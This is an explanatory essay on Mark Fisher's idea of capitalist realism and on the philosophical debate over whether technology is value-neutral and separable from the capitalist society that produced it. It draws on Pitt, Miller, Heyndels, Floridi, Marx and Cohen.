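# Capitalist realism and whether technology can be separated from the social system that produces it

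## What capitalist realism is, and what separating technology from society would mean

Capitalist realism is the widespread sense that capitalism is the only workable political and economic system, and that people can no longer even imagine a coherent alternative. The term in this sense comes from Mark Fisher (1968–2017), a British writer who also taught in a further education college. His book *Capitalist Realism* (2009) develops the idea through film, pop music, schools and mental illness. Machines are a minor subject in the book, but its argument bears on an older dispute over whether any society can turn machines to its own ends, or whether machines bring with them the economic and political arrangements under which they were made. Anyone who believes that modern technology and capitalism cannot be separated has a strong reason to believe that no alternative to capitalism could work.

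Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most productive property, most people work for wages, and firms compete for profit. A country can run public hospitals and railways and still be capitalist by this definition.

Fisher's definition combines a claim about viability with a claim about imagination. The first can hold without the second, since a reader of utopian novels may picture several other systems in detail and still think that none of them would last a year. The claim about imagination is the bolder one. The phrase predates Fisher. A group of German Pop artists used it in the 1960s, and Michael Schudson used it in a 1984 book on advertising, in both cases as a parody of "socialist realism", the official art of the Soviet bloc. Fisher applied it much more broadly, to an atmosphere that affects culture, work and education and acts as "a kind of invisible barrier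 constraining thought and action".

### The saying about the end of the world

Fisher explained his term "capitalist realism" with the saying that people can imagine the end of the world more easily than the end of capitalism. He noted that people attribute the saying to Fredric Jameson, the American Marxist literary critic, and to Slavoj Žižek, the Slovenian philosopher. Jameson published it in two quite different forms.

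The earlier form is in the introduction to Jameson's *The Seeds of Time* (1994). The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole located it on page xii in *quote*, a 2019 message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Jameson wrote that people now seem to have less trouble picturing the "thoroughgoing deterioration of the earth and of nature" than a collapse of late capitalism, and suggested that the cause might be "some weakness in our imaginations". The book grew out of lectures he gave in 1991 (Haines, *Utopia Hurts*, 2024), but the sentence may have been written later.

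The popular version of the passage omits its context. In *The Cultural Turn*, a 1998 collection that reprints it, Jameson first describes a conflict between feeling and judgement. People feel from daily experience that their economic system is eternal, and although they judge this most improbable, they have no plausible account of how the system might end. Later in the same essay, he argues that this is because people can think of another system only as the cancellation of this one, so utopia looks to them like the loss of everything they know, including the pleasures of shopping and fashion.

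The second form dates from 2003. In *Future City*, an essay on the architect Rem Koolhaas, Jameson credited an unnamed "someone" with the remark that people find "the end of the world" easier to imagine than "the end of capitalism". He then revised the remark, suggesting that writers were now trying to imagine capitalism by imagining the end of the world.

The "someone" Jameson credits with the saying seems more likely to be Jameson himself than the American critic H. Bruce Franklin. Nine years earlier, Jameson had compared in print how easily people imagine the end of the world and the end of capitalism. Hatherley (2024), in *Fredric Jameson's capitalist horror show*, thinks Jameson was slyly making a myth of his own line, as Marx did when he credited Hegel with a remark about history that Marx had made up. O'Toole passed on a blog post that traces the saying to Franklin (1979), whose essay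 on the novelist J. G. Ballard, *What are we to make of J.G. Ballard's Apocalypse?*, charged Ballard with "mistaking the end of capitalism for the end of the world". Jameson names Ballard a few lines before he mentions "someone", which gives this theory some support, but Franklin accused one novelist of confusing the two endings and did not compare how easily people imagine them. Žižek has a variant, quoted by the critic Tony Myers, about the difficulty of imagining "a far more modest change in the mode of production", that is, in the economic system.

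Between 1994 and 2009 the thought hardened. Jameson's first version was tentative, ecological and comparative. Fisher's definition replaced "easier" with "impossible".

### How capitalist realism works

Fisher thought capitalist realism took shape in the 1980s. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990, defended her programme of privatisation and free markets with the slogan "there is no alternative". When her government moved to close coal mines, the miners went on strike for a year, in 1984–85, and lost. Supporters of the closures argued that keeping the pits open was not "economically realistic". Fisher thought the defeat's symbolism mattered at least as much as its practical effects, and he called Thatcher's doctrine a self-fulfilling prophecy. When a government declares a course unrealistic and defeats the people pursuing it, the course becomes unrealistic because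 nobody strong enough to pursue it remains. Fisher also doubted the accounting behind the closures, since taxpayers went on to pay incapacity and other benefits to people harmed by the loss of such industries, but he gave no figures to compare with the cost of keeping the mines open.

The collapse of the Soviet bloc then removed capitalism's last large rival. This was one of Fisher's reasons for wanting a new term, even though Jameson's "postmodernism" already covered much of the same ground. Jameson had first written about postmodern culture when political alternatives still existed, at least in name. By 2009 a generation had grown up without them, and Fisher believed that for most Europeans and North Americans under twenty the lack of alternatives was no longer even an issue.

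Fisher called the form this outlook took in public services "business ontology". An ontology is an account of what exists, and Fisher meant that people had come to treat the idea that schools and hospitals should run like businesses as an obvious fact rather than a value someone might dispute. His own college's funding depended on targets for exam results, attendance and student retention, so it could not afford to exclude anyone, however little work they did. Hospitals with targets for operations and waiting times carried out many routine procedures instead of a few urgent ones. Staff in both places learned to produce good figures at the expense of the work the figures were supposed to measure, a pattern Fisher named "market Stalinism". He used recent history to challenge the idea that this outlook was a natural fact. In 1975 hardly anyone in Britain could have imagined weak unions, private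 railways or the privatisations of the 1980s. What counted as realistic changed within a decade because people organised to change it.

This is harder to contest because Fisher thought capitalism did not depend on people's approval. Older critics had worried about incorporation, in which rebels make something subversive and an industry buys it up and sells it back to the public. Fisher argued that this had given way to "precorporation", in which capitalist culture shapes people's desires, aspirations and hopes before they act on them. On this view, "alternative" and "independent" music were styles within the mainstream from the start. His example was Kurt Cobain, the singer of Nirvana, who in Fisher's telling knew that "nothing runs better on MTV than a protest against MTV". Fisher thought capitalist culture could accommodate open hostility to business just as easily. In the Pixar film *Wall-E*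 (2008), one giant corporation is to blame for ruining the Earth. Fisher argued that such a film performs the audience's anti-capitalism for them, so that they can go on consuming with a clear conscience. He called this "interpassivity", a term he took from the philosopher Robert Pfaller. If he is right, neither anti-corporate films nor anti-corporate opinions count as evidence against capitalist realism, which also makes the concept hard to test.

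Fisher used the term "reflexive impotence" for how capitalist realism feels to people living under it. His students seemed politically disengaged compared with the French students who were then marching against labour reforms. He argued that they knew things were bad but believed they could do nothing about it, and that this, rather than apathy or cynicism, explained their disengagement. By not acting, they helped to make the belief true. He linked this attitude to rising mental distress, citing figures from the psychologist Oliver James. In 1982, 16 per cent of thirty-six-year-old women reported trouble with nerves or low mood, compared with 29 per cent of thirty-year-old women in 2000. Among men, the figure rose from 8 to 13 per cent. Fisher argued that when doctors and patients attribute such distress to individual brain chemistry or family background, nobody asks about its social causes.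 The evidence is thin for such a broad claim. The observations come from one teacher at one college, and James's figures compare people of different ages and do not isolate the cause of the increase. Reflexive impotence has held up better as a description of a recognisable state of mind than as an explanation of it.

Fisher was writing about capitalist realism during the 2008 financial crisis, when some observers expected capitalism to collapse. Governments instead rescued the banks, on the ground that letting them fail was unthinkable. Fisher read the rescue as a massive reassertion that there is no alternative to capitalism. He thought the crisis had nonetheless discredited neoliberalism, the politics of privatisation, deregulation and market competition, even though its assumptions still guided policy by default. He also thought capitalist realism could outlive neoliberalism by attaching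 itself to social democracy or to an authoritarian state.

### Why the environment exposes a limit

In Fisher's view, moral criticism cannot shake capitalist realism. A capitalist realist can agree that the system causes poverty, famine and war, but reply that suffering is part of life and that hoping to end it is naive. A serious challenge would have to show that the system fails by its own standard because its "realism" is unrealistic. To describe such a failure, Fisher used the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's distinction between "reality" and "the Real". Reality is the orderly picture of the world that people live by. The Real is whatever that picture has to suppress in order to hold together, and people glimpse it only where the picture breaks down.

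His leading example was environmental catastrophe. He acknowledged that companies put climate change in their advertisements rather than suppress it, but answered that they cannot absorb its implication for capitalism. Capital needs a constantly expanding market, he argued, and expansion consumes a finite Earth, so capitalism "is by its very nature opposed to any notion of sustainability". The usual view instead assumes that resources are infinite and that the market can solve any problem. In his last chapter he concluded that some form of rationing is inevitable, and that the open question is whether people will manage it collectively or have it forced on them by authoritarian means when it is already too late.

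The argument depends on its middle step, which Fisher asserted without much support. If economies can grow while their emissions and use of materials fall fast enough, the conclusion does not follow, and he offered no data on whether they can. A more modest version of the argument survives this objection. In capitalist realism, capitalism is presented as the only system that works, but a system that works only while its side effects stay bearable has not earned that description. The argument also casts doubt on Jameson's 1994 comparison, which treats the ruin of nature and the breakdown of capitalism as separate events. If Fisher was right, the ruin of nature would bring on the breakdown of capitalism, so a person who can picture the first is already some way towards picturing the second.

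Collective management of resources would need power grids, sensors, factories and logistics software. Capitalist economies produced most of those now in use, so collective management depends in large part on whether another kind of society could use them.

### Four questions about separating technology from society

Many participants in this dispute use Karl Marx's terms. His term "productive forces" means the tools, machines, materials, skills and knowledge that people use in production, and "relations of production" means who owns and controls those forces and the work that people do with them. A power loom belongs to the productive forces, while the mill owner's title to it and the weaver's wage contract belong to the relations of production. Asking whether technology is separable roughly means asking whether a society can keep the looms while changing who owns them and the terms on which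 weavers work. Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

"Separable" can mean several things, however, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The question may be whether people can judge, design, transfer or run a technology independently of the social system that produced it. The answers can differ widely even for a single technology, such as an app that sends couriers to collect restaurant meals. In a simple version, the software estimates when the kitchen will finish an order, checks where the couriers are, and offers the job to one of them, with a fee and a few seconds to accept. It also logs refusals, and couriers who frequently refuse jobs receive fewer offers. The company pays couriers for each delivery but not for the time they spend waiting.

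Whether we can judge the app apart from its uses depends on which part we are judging. We can judge the route-finding this way, because the program either finds the shortest way across town or fails to, whether the bag holds insulin or cigarettes. But the log of refusals exists to penalize couriers who say no, so anyone who assesses how well it does this is already assessing a way of treating couriers.

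*Would another system have designed it differently?* Very probably. Suppose that the software gives every possible pairing of a courier with an order a score, and chooses the pairing with the lowest:

score = a × (minutes the customer will wait) + b × (fee to the courier) − c × (minutes the courier has already waited without work)

The constants a, b and c set how much each item counts. A high value of c sends jobs to the couriers who have been idle longest. A company that does not pay for idle time has little reason to set c above zero, except to stop too many couriers from quitting. A cooperative owned by the couriers would set it higher, because its members would bear the loss from idle time themselves. In this example, a relation of production is encoded in the program as the value of a single constant. The comparison is hypothetical, because nobody can inspect the app that a different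 society would have written. The nearest available evidence is what institutions with other owners have built.

*Can it serve other owners and ends?* It can, with some work. A city health service could use the same matching program to send nurses to patients if it changed the constants and removed the log of refusals. But it would need more than a copy of the software, because the company's advantage also comes from its map data, its servers, and its thousands of existing customers and restaurants.

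*Does running it demand a certain form of authority?* It demands coordination, because two couriers must not turn up for the same meal. Everyone on shift has to accept a common record of who has taken which job and a common rule for allocating the next one. This limits individual freedom at work, and it would bind the members of a cooperative as firmly as it binds the company's couriers. But the need for coordination doesn't determine who makes the rule. Shareholders, a city council or a monthly vote of the couriers could set the three constants.

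A capitalist firm shaped the design of this app, but another owner could take it over and change it, and the app doesn't require a particular kind of boss. Others may therefore be able to use a machine even if its design was not neutral to begin with. The answers might be different for a nuclear power station or a social network. Capitalist realism can take the form of a habit of not asking these questions. People see the only existing version of a technology and assume that its ownership, design and chain of command are inseparable.

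Defenders of the value-neutrality thesis hold that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, so the people who run a harsh dispatch app are to blame for its harshness. Marx, Lenin and Fisher argued, with different reservations, that a society leaving capitalism could take over the technology capitalism had produced. The Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri, the American historian David Noble and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg held that the priorities of owners and managers shape the design of machines, and that a different society would have to redesign them. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, or are strongly compatible with one, whoever owns them. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the British philosopher Nick Land, who agree on little else, both described technology as developing by its own logic, outside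 the control of any government or class.

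## The view that technology is a neutral tool

According to the value-neutrality thesis, technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and only the people who use it deserve praise or blame. The same knife, for example, can peel an orange for a hungry person or kill an innocent one. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), the philosopher Boaz Miller notes that most of his colleagues who study technology reject the thesis, while the general public and many engineers take it for granted. Its most thorough defender is Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, whose chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014) takes its title from a slogan of the American gun lobby. If Pitt is right, a society that took over capitalism's machines would need to worry only about how people used them, not about values in the machines themselves.

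### Pitt's argument

Pitt began by asking what a value is. A definition that made it impossible for objects to have values would have settled the argument in advance, so he looked for one that left the question open. He chose "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that motivates people to act. Someone who values clean rivers, for example, prefers a world that has them and acts on that preference. A bridge has no preferences, so if it has a value at all, it must somehow contain a person's preference.

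Pitt's test case was Langdon Winner's claim, which historians dispute, that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses and the black New Yorkers who rode them. Pitt was willing to suppose that Moses had racist aims, but he asked where in the bridge anyone could find them. A blueprint of an overpass gives numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on it marks the clearance as a moral value and the depth as ordinary engineering. The bridge itself is bricks, stones and pavement. Pitt asked of the values supposedly inside it, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" In his view, the racism remained in Moses's mind. He also considered whether values might be a special kind of property that no physical examination could detect, but replied that people who say the value is in the bridge and cannot say where are speaking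 in metaphor.

Miller reconstructs this reasoning as an argument with two premises. The first is that if artefacts hold values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that nobody can. The conclusion is that artefacts hold no values, or only in a trivial sense.

Pitt accepted that technology is value-laden in a trivial sense, because people's values enter into every design. He took from the philosopher Richard Rudner the point that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Miller gives the example of engineers who must choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a much cheaper new one. How certain they need to be that the new method is safe depends on how much they care about safety and about money. Every product of human decisions reflects value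 judgements in this way, so Pitt concluded that calling technology "value-laden" does not identify anything particular to technology.

Pitt added that a complex object reflects too many values for anyone to single one out. Virginia Tech's president may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career and other people think it has no place in a university. An F-16 fighter jet is a weapon, but some people admire it chiefly as engineering. Pitt thought it arbitrary to pick one of these as the value of the object. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, cite a passage where he separates three versions of his thesis. In the strong version, artefacts contain no values. In the weaker version, they may contain values, but so many that saying so conveys nothing significant. In the third,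 nobody knows whether artefacts contain values, because nobody knows what values look like. Pitt wrote that he had mainly been defending the weaker version. A single clear counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weaker one could still hold for most complex objects.

### Responsibility and regulation

Pitt also suspected that people who attribute values to objects want to escape blame for what they do with them, and he insisted that "You can't blame the machine". If only people have values, every misuse can be traced to someone who chose it. He called the arguments of critics who blame nuclear power plants or capitalist enterprises for the world's moral disorders "little more than conspiracy theory run amok". Costa and Andrade reply that no conspiracy is necessary. Economics textbooks treat pollution as an ordinary market failure, in which a transaction imposes losses on people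 who took no part in it, and firms keep polluting because it is profitable.

Belief in neutrality can also help people escape blame. Miller points to arms dealers who say they merely supply neutral tools, and to Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. Speer later wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", and he attributed the technicians' lack of scruple to the apparent moral neutrality of technology. These examples do not settle whether the thesis is true, because people can misuse true beliefs too.

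Supporters of the thesis usually conclude that governments should regulate what people do with technology and leave its development alone. Danaher (2017), in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observed that the thesis suggests a general policy of free and open innovation and seems to absolve inventors of the harm their inventions do. Feenberg, in *On Guns and other Devices*, notes that the National Rifle Association combines its slogan with opposition to gun control. However, the thesis does not require either policy. A government that considers rifles morally neutral can still restrict their sale because it expects people to shoot one another with them. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, side with Pitt but still assign duties to users and to the institutions that select, deploy and regulate technologies. A supporter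 of neutrality cannot, though, condemn a design without referring to what people will probably do with it.

### Miller's test for values in objects

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises, starting with the definition of value. A person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any, so a value need not motivate anyone. Miller instead defines a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether a physical object can embody one.

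Miller then distinguishes whether a value is present from whether people can detect it. Some cities have put high bars between the seats of public benches. The bars prevent homeless people from lying down to sleep, and most passers-by never notice. He argues that such designs work so well partly because they attract less attention and opposition than an explicit rule would.

People can nevertheless identify values in objects, and Miller proposes a test for doing so. An artefact embodies a value if it meets three conditions: it performs a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bench's function is to keep homeless people from sleeping there, and the bars are necessary for it. The third condition requires investigation, because bars can also help frail people stand up. An investigator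 would have to check whether the bars are the right height for that, what the council wrote when it ordered them, and whether it chose benches where people had been sleeping. The claim that the bench embodies hostility to homeless people could then turn out to be false, so it has the factual content that Pitt said such claims lacked. The third condition also limits the test, because a designer with mixed motives can usually produce a second justification.

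Miller does not claim that the test identifies every case. In 2009 two people posted a video of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. The camera does not meet the test, because none of its features was meant to exclude anyone, but Miller thinks the fault revealed the makers' unspoken assumptions about who their customers would be.

To answer the charge of triviality, he points out that objects last. Attitudes to race in the United States changed greatly after Moses's time, but a low bridge stays low. The New York subway is full of staircases and narrow platforms. The city would have to dig much of it up to make it accessible to disabled people, although the original builders could have provided access far more easily. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a Commodore Amiga computer from the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning of nineteen schools in 2015, and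 replacing it would have cost between $1.5 million and $2 million. Unlike most decisions, one built into an object can go on constraining people long after everyone involved has died or changed their minds.

This is Miller's best point. Pitt could accept the facts behind it, but he would describe them as the lasting effects of Moses's choice and deny that the choice is "in" the bridge. To that extent, they disagree about wording. Miller thinks more is at stake, because engineers who regard their products as neutral tend to treat moral questions as somebody else's job.

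### Heyndels on what an artefact is

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks he argued for it badly. The fact that people overlook the purpose of the bars on a bench shows only that the purpose is hard to identify. Similarly, a programmer might be able to tell from the source code of Twitter, now X, whether it promotes its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. Miller's point that a danger sign must have the right shape and reflective surface to promote safety does not help either, because Pitt could agree and reply that the metal and paint still have no concern for anyone's safety.

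Heyndels argues that Pitt goes wrong by describing a bridge as bricks and pavement. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but not that it is a bad hammer, because an object is good or bad as a hammer only in relation to its purpose. Even describing it as a hammer requires mentioning its function and the people who intended it to have that function. Pitt left both out of his description of the overpass before he looked for values in it, so he could not have identified it as a bridge either.

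Researchers routinely identify functions. Biologists establish what hearts do and why animals have them, and historians use archives to work out what Moses wanted and correct one another's accounts. Heyndels classifies the functions of artefacts by whether anybody intended them, and by whether they explain why the object exists or only describe what it contributes to a larger system. The Netherlands has sea dikes because people wanted protection from floods. Totem poles may have lasted partly because they strengthened a group's identity, even if nobody intended this. A camera that cannot follow dark-skinned faces adds to social inequality, although no one intended this and it does not explain why the camera exists. Heyndels concludes that if people made a thing for a morally good or bad purpose and mostly use it for that purpose, it embodies the corresponding value, and researchers can discover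 this with ordinary research methods.

Heyndels's inference from an object to its function is more secure than his inference from that function to a moral value. Two people can agree about why a council put bars on its benches and still disagree about whether this was cruel or sensible. Archival records can show what the council intended, but the moral judgement needs a further premise. Unintended functions raise another difficulty, because Heyndels admits that almost everything contributes to almost every system around it. His example is a water bottle that contributes to the global economy. If contributing to an unjust system were enough to give an object a bad value, a critic of capitalism could condemn almost any product. Heyndels avoids this by requiring evidence that the particular object does harm, including proper statistics and a check of other explanations.

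Heyndels also has to explain how an object's value can change. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2021), Klenk objected that if an artefact's values depend on its designers' intentions, those values are hard to know and can never change. He proposed that artefacts carry values by making certain actions more likely in given circumstances. Heyndels still bases values on intentions, but he includes those of users. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not invent dynamite to kill people, but its use in killing helps explain why people went on making it. This answers Klenk's objection but concedes something to Pitt, because it means that users help determine an object's value.

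### Floridi's double charge

In *On Good and Evil* (2023), Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, uses a ball to explain why he thinks the word "neutral" hides the difference between two situations. A ball may lie still because nothing is pushing it, or because two equal forces are pushing it from opposite sides, in which case it will roll as soon as one grows stronger. Floridi argues that no technology resembles the first case, because people always design for some users and uses rather than others. Many technologies resemble the second. He calls them "double-charged", meaning that they have a pull towards good and a pull towards evil, which may or may not balance.

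Designers can change the balance. A microwave oven that stops when someone opens the door is safer than one that keeps running, and a gun that fires only for its verified owner would prevent some accidents. Floridi therefore objects to the common advice that lawmakers should regulate only the deployment of artificial intelligence, not its design and development. Regulating use comes too late to affect choices designers have already made.

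The metaphor works well for comparing two versions of one product but less well for assessing a whole technology, because forces on a ball add up and moral considerations may not. Heyndels had raised this doubt about a different proposal, that every artefact contains conflicting values that cancel out, and it applies to Floridi too. Floridi says that the good force in digital technologies is much stronger than the evil one, at least when people design them properly, but he offers no way of measuring either. He accepts that countries may reasonably judge facial recognition differently.

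### Pitt's restatement and later replies

Pitt returned to the subject in "Value-Free Technology?", a chapter that *Technology Ethics* (Robson and Tsou 2023) pairs with an opposing one by the philosopher David Morrow. Morrow bases his case on incentives rather than on values inside objects. According to Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi, he argues that technologies change people's incentives by making some actions easier and others harder. Because people respond to incentives, technologies steer their behaviour, sometimes with bad results that no user wanted. His main example is social media, which can produce echo chambers and addictive use even when every user means well.

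Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi prefer Pitt's position. They argue that evidence about behaviour cannot show that a technology has values, and that Morrow's emphasis on designers assigns too little responsibility to users and institutions. They are right that having predictable effects is different from having values. But a legislator deciding whether to regulate the design of a social network needs to know its effects, and Morrow's argument gives a reason to consider more than its users' intentions.

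The two sides also disagree about facial recognition programs that make more mistakes with black faces than with white ones. In a 2023 chapter, Pitt blames programmers who supplied biased instructions and data. Costa and Andrade reply that the program could have treated people unfairly even if the programmers had no prejudice. Pitt's approach can explain this case if programmers can also be blamed for carelessness. Heyndels rejects neutrality and thinks objects embody values, but he still holds designers responsible for ignorance they could have avoided.

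Artificial intelligence also challenges Pitt's argument. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that the models behind artificial agents, which make their own decisions in pursuit of goals, can include representations of moral values. Danaher had already remarked that technology would stop being neutral if it developed preferences and acted on them. Pitt's own definition implies the same. He defined a value as an endorsement that motivates action, so a machine that really endorsed something and acted on it would have values. This objection does not affect his argument about bridges, but whether the argument applies to artificial agents depends on whether they really endorse anything, which is unsettled.

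### A kitchen knife and a death-camp furnace

Miller draws on the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in which the Nazis burned the bodies of the people they murdered, most of them Jews. These furnaces had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, to speed up the work. They had no ornament, and they did not keep different people's ashes apart, because no mourners would come to collect them.

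Everyone in this dispute can accept that a kitchen knife is not evil. Pitt sees it as steel and wood, with all the values supplied by its users. Miller's test does not count against it, since a sharp edge has an obvious innocent justification. Heyndels can also call it neutral, because he denies only that every artefact must be neutral. Floridi would say that its two charges roughly balance, and that a different design would shift them. For example, a bayonet is long and pointed enough to reach a human heart, while a child's blunt butter knife can hardly kill anyone.

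On the strong version of Pitt's thesis, the camp furnace is as neutral as the knife, and all the evil belongs to the people who ordered, designed and operated it. This view still holds the guilty responsible, but it also implies that nothing was wrong with the design itself. His weaker version fits the case badly, because the furnace's purpose is clear even if the engineers may have worked for pay, promotion or professional pride. Costa and Andrade distinguish an object's function from its uses and from its makers' reasons for taking part. A chair that someone throws in a fight is still for sitting on. They add that people can condemn the camps for the goal they served without settling whether objects contain values.

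By Miller's test, the furnace embodies evil, because its unusual features served mass murder and had no other reasonable justification. The physical evidence alone is not quite enough to show this, since a city might also want high-capacity furnaces without ornament during a plague. The historical record of who ordered these furnaces and why rules out that explanation, so the example supports Heyndels's view that one must know an artefact's function and its makers' intentions before judging it. For Floridi, such a device has virtually no balance left. His own example is the torture machine in Kafka's story *In the Penal Colony*, which carves a prisoner's sentence into his skin over twelve hours.

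The strong thesis can hold for the furnace only if "the object" means just the metal and brick. Most people who ask whether a technology is good or bad are asking about more than its materials. Pitt's weaker thesis remains plausible for things with many purposes, such as stadiums and computers, but fails for things with only one.

### What neutrality would settle

The thesis directly answers only one of the four questions about separability, which is whether people can judge a technology apart from the society that made it. If Pitt is right, they can judge how well the technology works, but any moral judgment applies to the people who make and use it.

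Even if technology is neutral, people in another social system might have designed it differently. A dispatch app for couriers could be neutral in Pitt's sense and still reflect the priorities of the company that wrote it. Pitt held that every design decision involves the values of the people who make it, which suggests that other owners would have designed the app differently.

If technology is neutral, new owners who want to use it for their own ends need not fear that the old owners' values will come with it, though they may still lack the spare parts, data or trained staff. Pitt's remark that machines do not make anyone do anything concerns an individual's choice to use them. It does not settle whether running a technology requires a certain form of authority, such as a central controller for a railway.

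Rejecting the view that technology is neutral does not prove that technology is inseparable from capitalism. Few of the critics' main examples concern private profit. Moses was a public official, the sea dikes protect whole populations, and the Nazi state built the death camps to exterminate people. Miller and Heyndels give good reasons to think that people can build purposes into objects, but connecting those purposes with capitalism requires a further argument about who usually commissions machines and what they want from them.

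Miller's point about durability is the most relevant in practice to a change of owners. A cooperative that took over the couriers' app could change a constant in its code in an afternoon, but a city that inherited an inaccessible subway would have to spend decades digging or live with the previous builders' priorities.

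## The view that technology made under capitalism can be taken over: Marx, Lenin and Fisher

Karl Marx (1818–83) believed that the factories of his day made workers' lives worse, but that workers would one day need those factories. He could hold both beliefs because he distinguished a machine from the use its owner makes of it. Lenin relied on the same distinction when he planned to take over Russia's banks, and so did Fisher when he asked how much of capitalism's technology a later society should keep. All three needed machines to be adaptable to new owners' ends, but not neutral in Pitt's sense.

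### Machinery and its capitalist use

In *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849), Marx remarked that a cotton-spinning machine is a machine for spinning cotton, and becomes capital only in certain relations. Its owner must be able to hire people who have no machines of their own, pay them a wage, and sell the yarn for more than it cost to make. If those people took over the mill and ran it for themselves, the machine would still spin cotton but would no longer be capital.

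Marx applied this idea to working hours in the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He argued that machinery in itself shortens the time it takes to make things, but its capitalist use lengthens the working day. A mill owner who has bought an expensive machine loses money whenever it stands idle, and a better model may appear before it has paid for itself, so he wants to run it for as many hours as he can. Spinners who owned the machine together could make as much yarn as before in fewer hours.

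Marx complained that the economists of his day could not imagine any use of machinery except the capitalist one, and so treated anyone who criticised that use as an enemy of progress. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, blaming the knife for a cut throat and asking the jury whether society meant to give up knives. The economists defended the owners of machinery by praising the machinery itself. Marx thought that workers who smashed machines also confused machinery with its capitalist use, and that it took them time and experience to learn to attack the form of society instead.

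### Was Marx a technological determinist?

Marx seems to tie machines to social systems much more closely in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), where he wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Taken literally, this means nobody can keep the steam-mill and get rid of the capitalist. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine* (1984), examined whether Marx really believed this.

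MacKenzie notes that the sentence is poor history. The historian Marc Bloch found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, because they could collect dues more easily from peasants who had to bring their grain to a central watermill. MacKenzie also points out that a strict determinist must accept both that technical change is the main cause of social change and that it has no social causes of its own.

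The best evidence for the first claim is a preface Marx published in 1859. In it, he wrote that relations of production correspond to a stage in the development of the productive forces and eventually become "fetters" on those forces, which begins an era of social revolution. But Marx also counted workers' skill and knowledge among the productive forces, so in his account people drive history at least as much as machines do.

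Marx's account of the industrial revolution in *Capital* contradicts the second claim. It begins with a change in ownership but not in technique. Impoverished spinners and weavers went to work for merchants, often at home and on the same kind of wheels and looms as before, but the merchant now owned the equipment and the product. Marx called this formal subsumption. The arrangement suited employers badly because workers stayed away on Mondays and embezzled raw materials. Employers then gathered workers under one roof and divided up the work. A wire might pass through seventy-two or even ninety-two pairs of hands before it became a needle. Dividing the work made labour cheaper and left workers who could perform only one step with little hope of setting up in business alone, but those with scarce skills could still resist. Machines weakened that resistance by taking over both the tool and the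 skill of handling it. Marx's term for capital's reorganisation of the work itself is real subsumption.

MacKenzie argues that Marx was not a strict determinist, but his argument makes a takeover look harder, because machines that employers introduced partly to control workers may be well suited to controlling them. Marx thought someone could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 purely as weapons against working-class revolt. MacKenzie finds that Marx "equivocated" on whether this motive affected the design of machines or only their use. In some passages Marx treated machinery as something capital abuses, but in another he wrote that a specifically capitalist form of production arises "at the technological level too". Panzieri later based a rival reading of Marx on the second idea.

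The history of one spinning machine supports both readings. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, predicted in 1835 that the self-acting mule, which automated much of the spinner's work, would restore order among the workers, and Marx quoted him. MacKenzie contrasts this prediction with the economic historian William Lazonick's research on Lancashire, where the adult men who had run the old machines kept their positions on the new ones, formed a strong union and won standard wage lists. Employers in New England later adopted a different machine, for ring spinning, hoping to curb the men who ran self-acting mules, whom they considered troublesome. An owner's purpose in buying a machine is a poor guide to its effects, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the machine differently.

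But Lazonick also found that employers' priorities had affected the design. Mill owners chose mules that were slightly less automatic than they could have been. A careless worker on a more automatic mule could leave tangles hidden inside the finished yarn. On the mules the owners chose, carelessness broke several hundred threads at once, so everybody could see the fault and the worker in charge lost piecework earnings. A cooperative that took over the mill would have inherited a machine with this penalty built in, though it could still have used the machine to spin cotton.

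### Cohen's material and social properties

The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen made Marx's distinction more exact in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He divided the properties of things into material and social ones. A description is social if it implies that some people have rights or powers over others, and material otherwise. "This machine has four hundred spindles" is a material description, while "This machine is capital" is social because it implies an owner who can keep others away from the machine and workers who must accept a wage to use it. Marx had applied the same reasoning to people when he wrote that a black man becomes a slave only in certain relations, which an examination of his body would not reveal.

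Pitt found no values in the materials of a bridge. Cohen would have agreed that nobody can find capital by taking a machine apart, but he considered the machine's social properties real. They depend on what people are entitled and able to do, so a change in ownership can alter them without physically changing the machine. This makes a takeover at least conceivable. Someone who confuses a machine's social properties with its material ones will suppose that abolishing capital means giving up the machines.

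Cohen also had a theory of why ownership changes. In a passage MacKenzie quotes, he wrote that an economic structure lasts because it "provides maximum scope for the fruitful use and development of the forces". This is a functional explanation, like saying that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. On this theory, capitalism survives while it develops the productive forces better than any available alternative would. Once it obstructs them, it gives way to a society that inherits them. Cohen gives technology a larger role in history than MacKenzie does, but a takeover is compatible with either view.

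Cohen shows that a machine and its status as capital are different things, but not that the machine's material properties will suit every kind of owner. The Lancashire mule's tendency to break all its threads at once was a material property that mill owners had chosen for a social reason.

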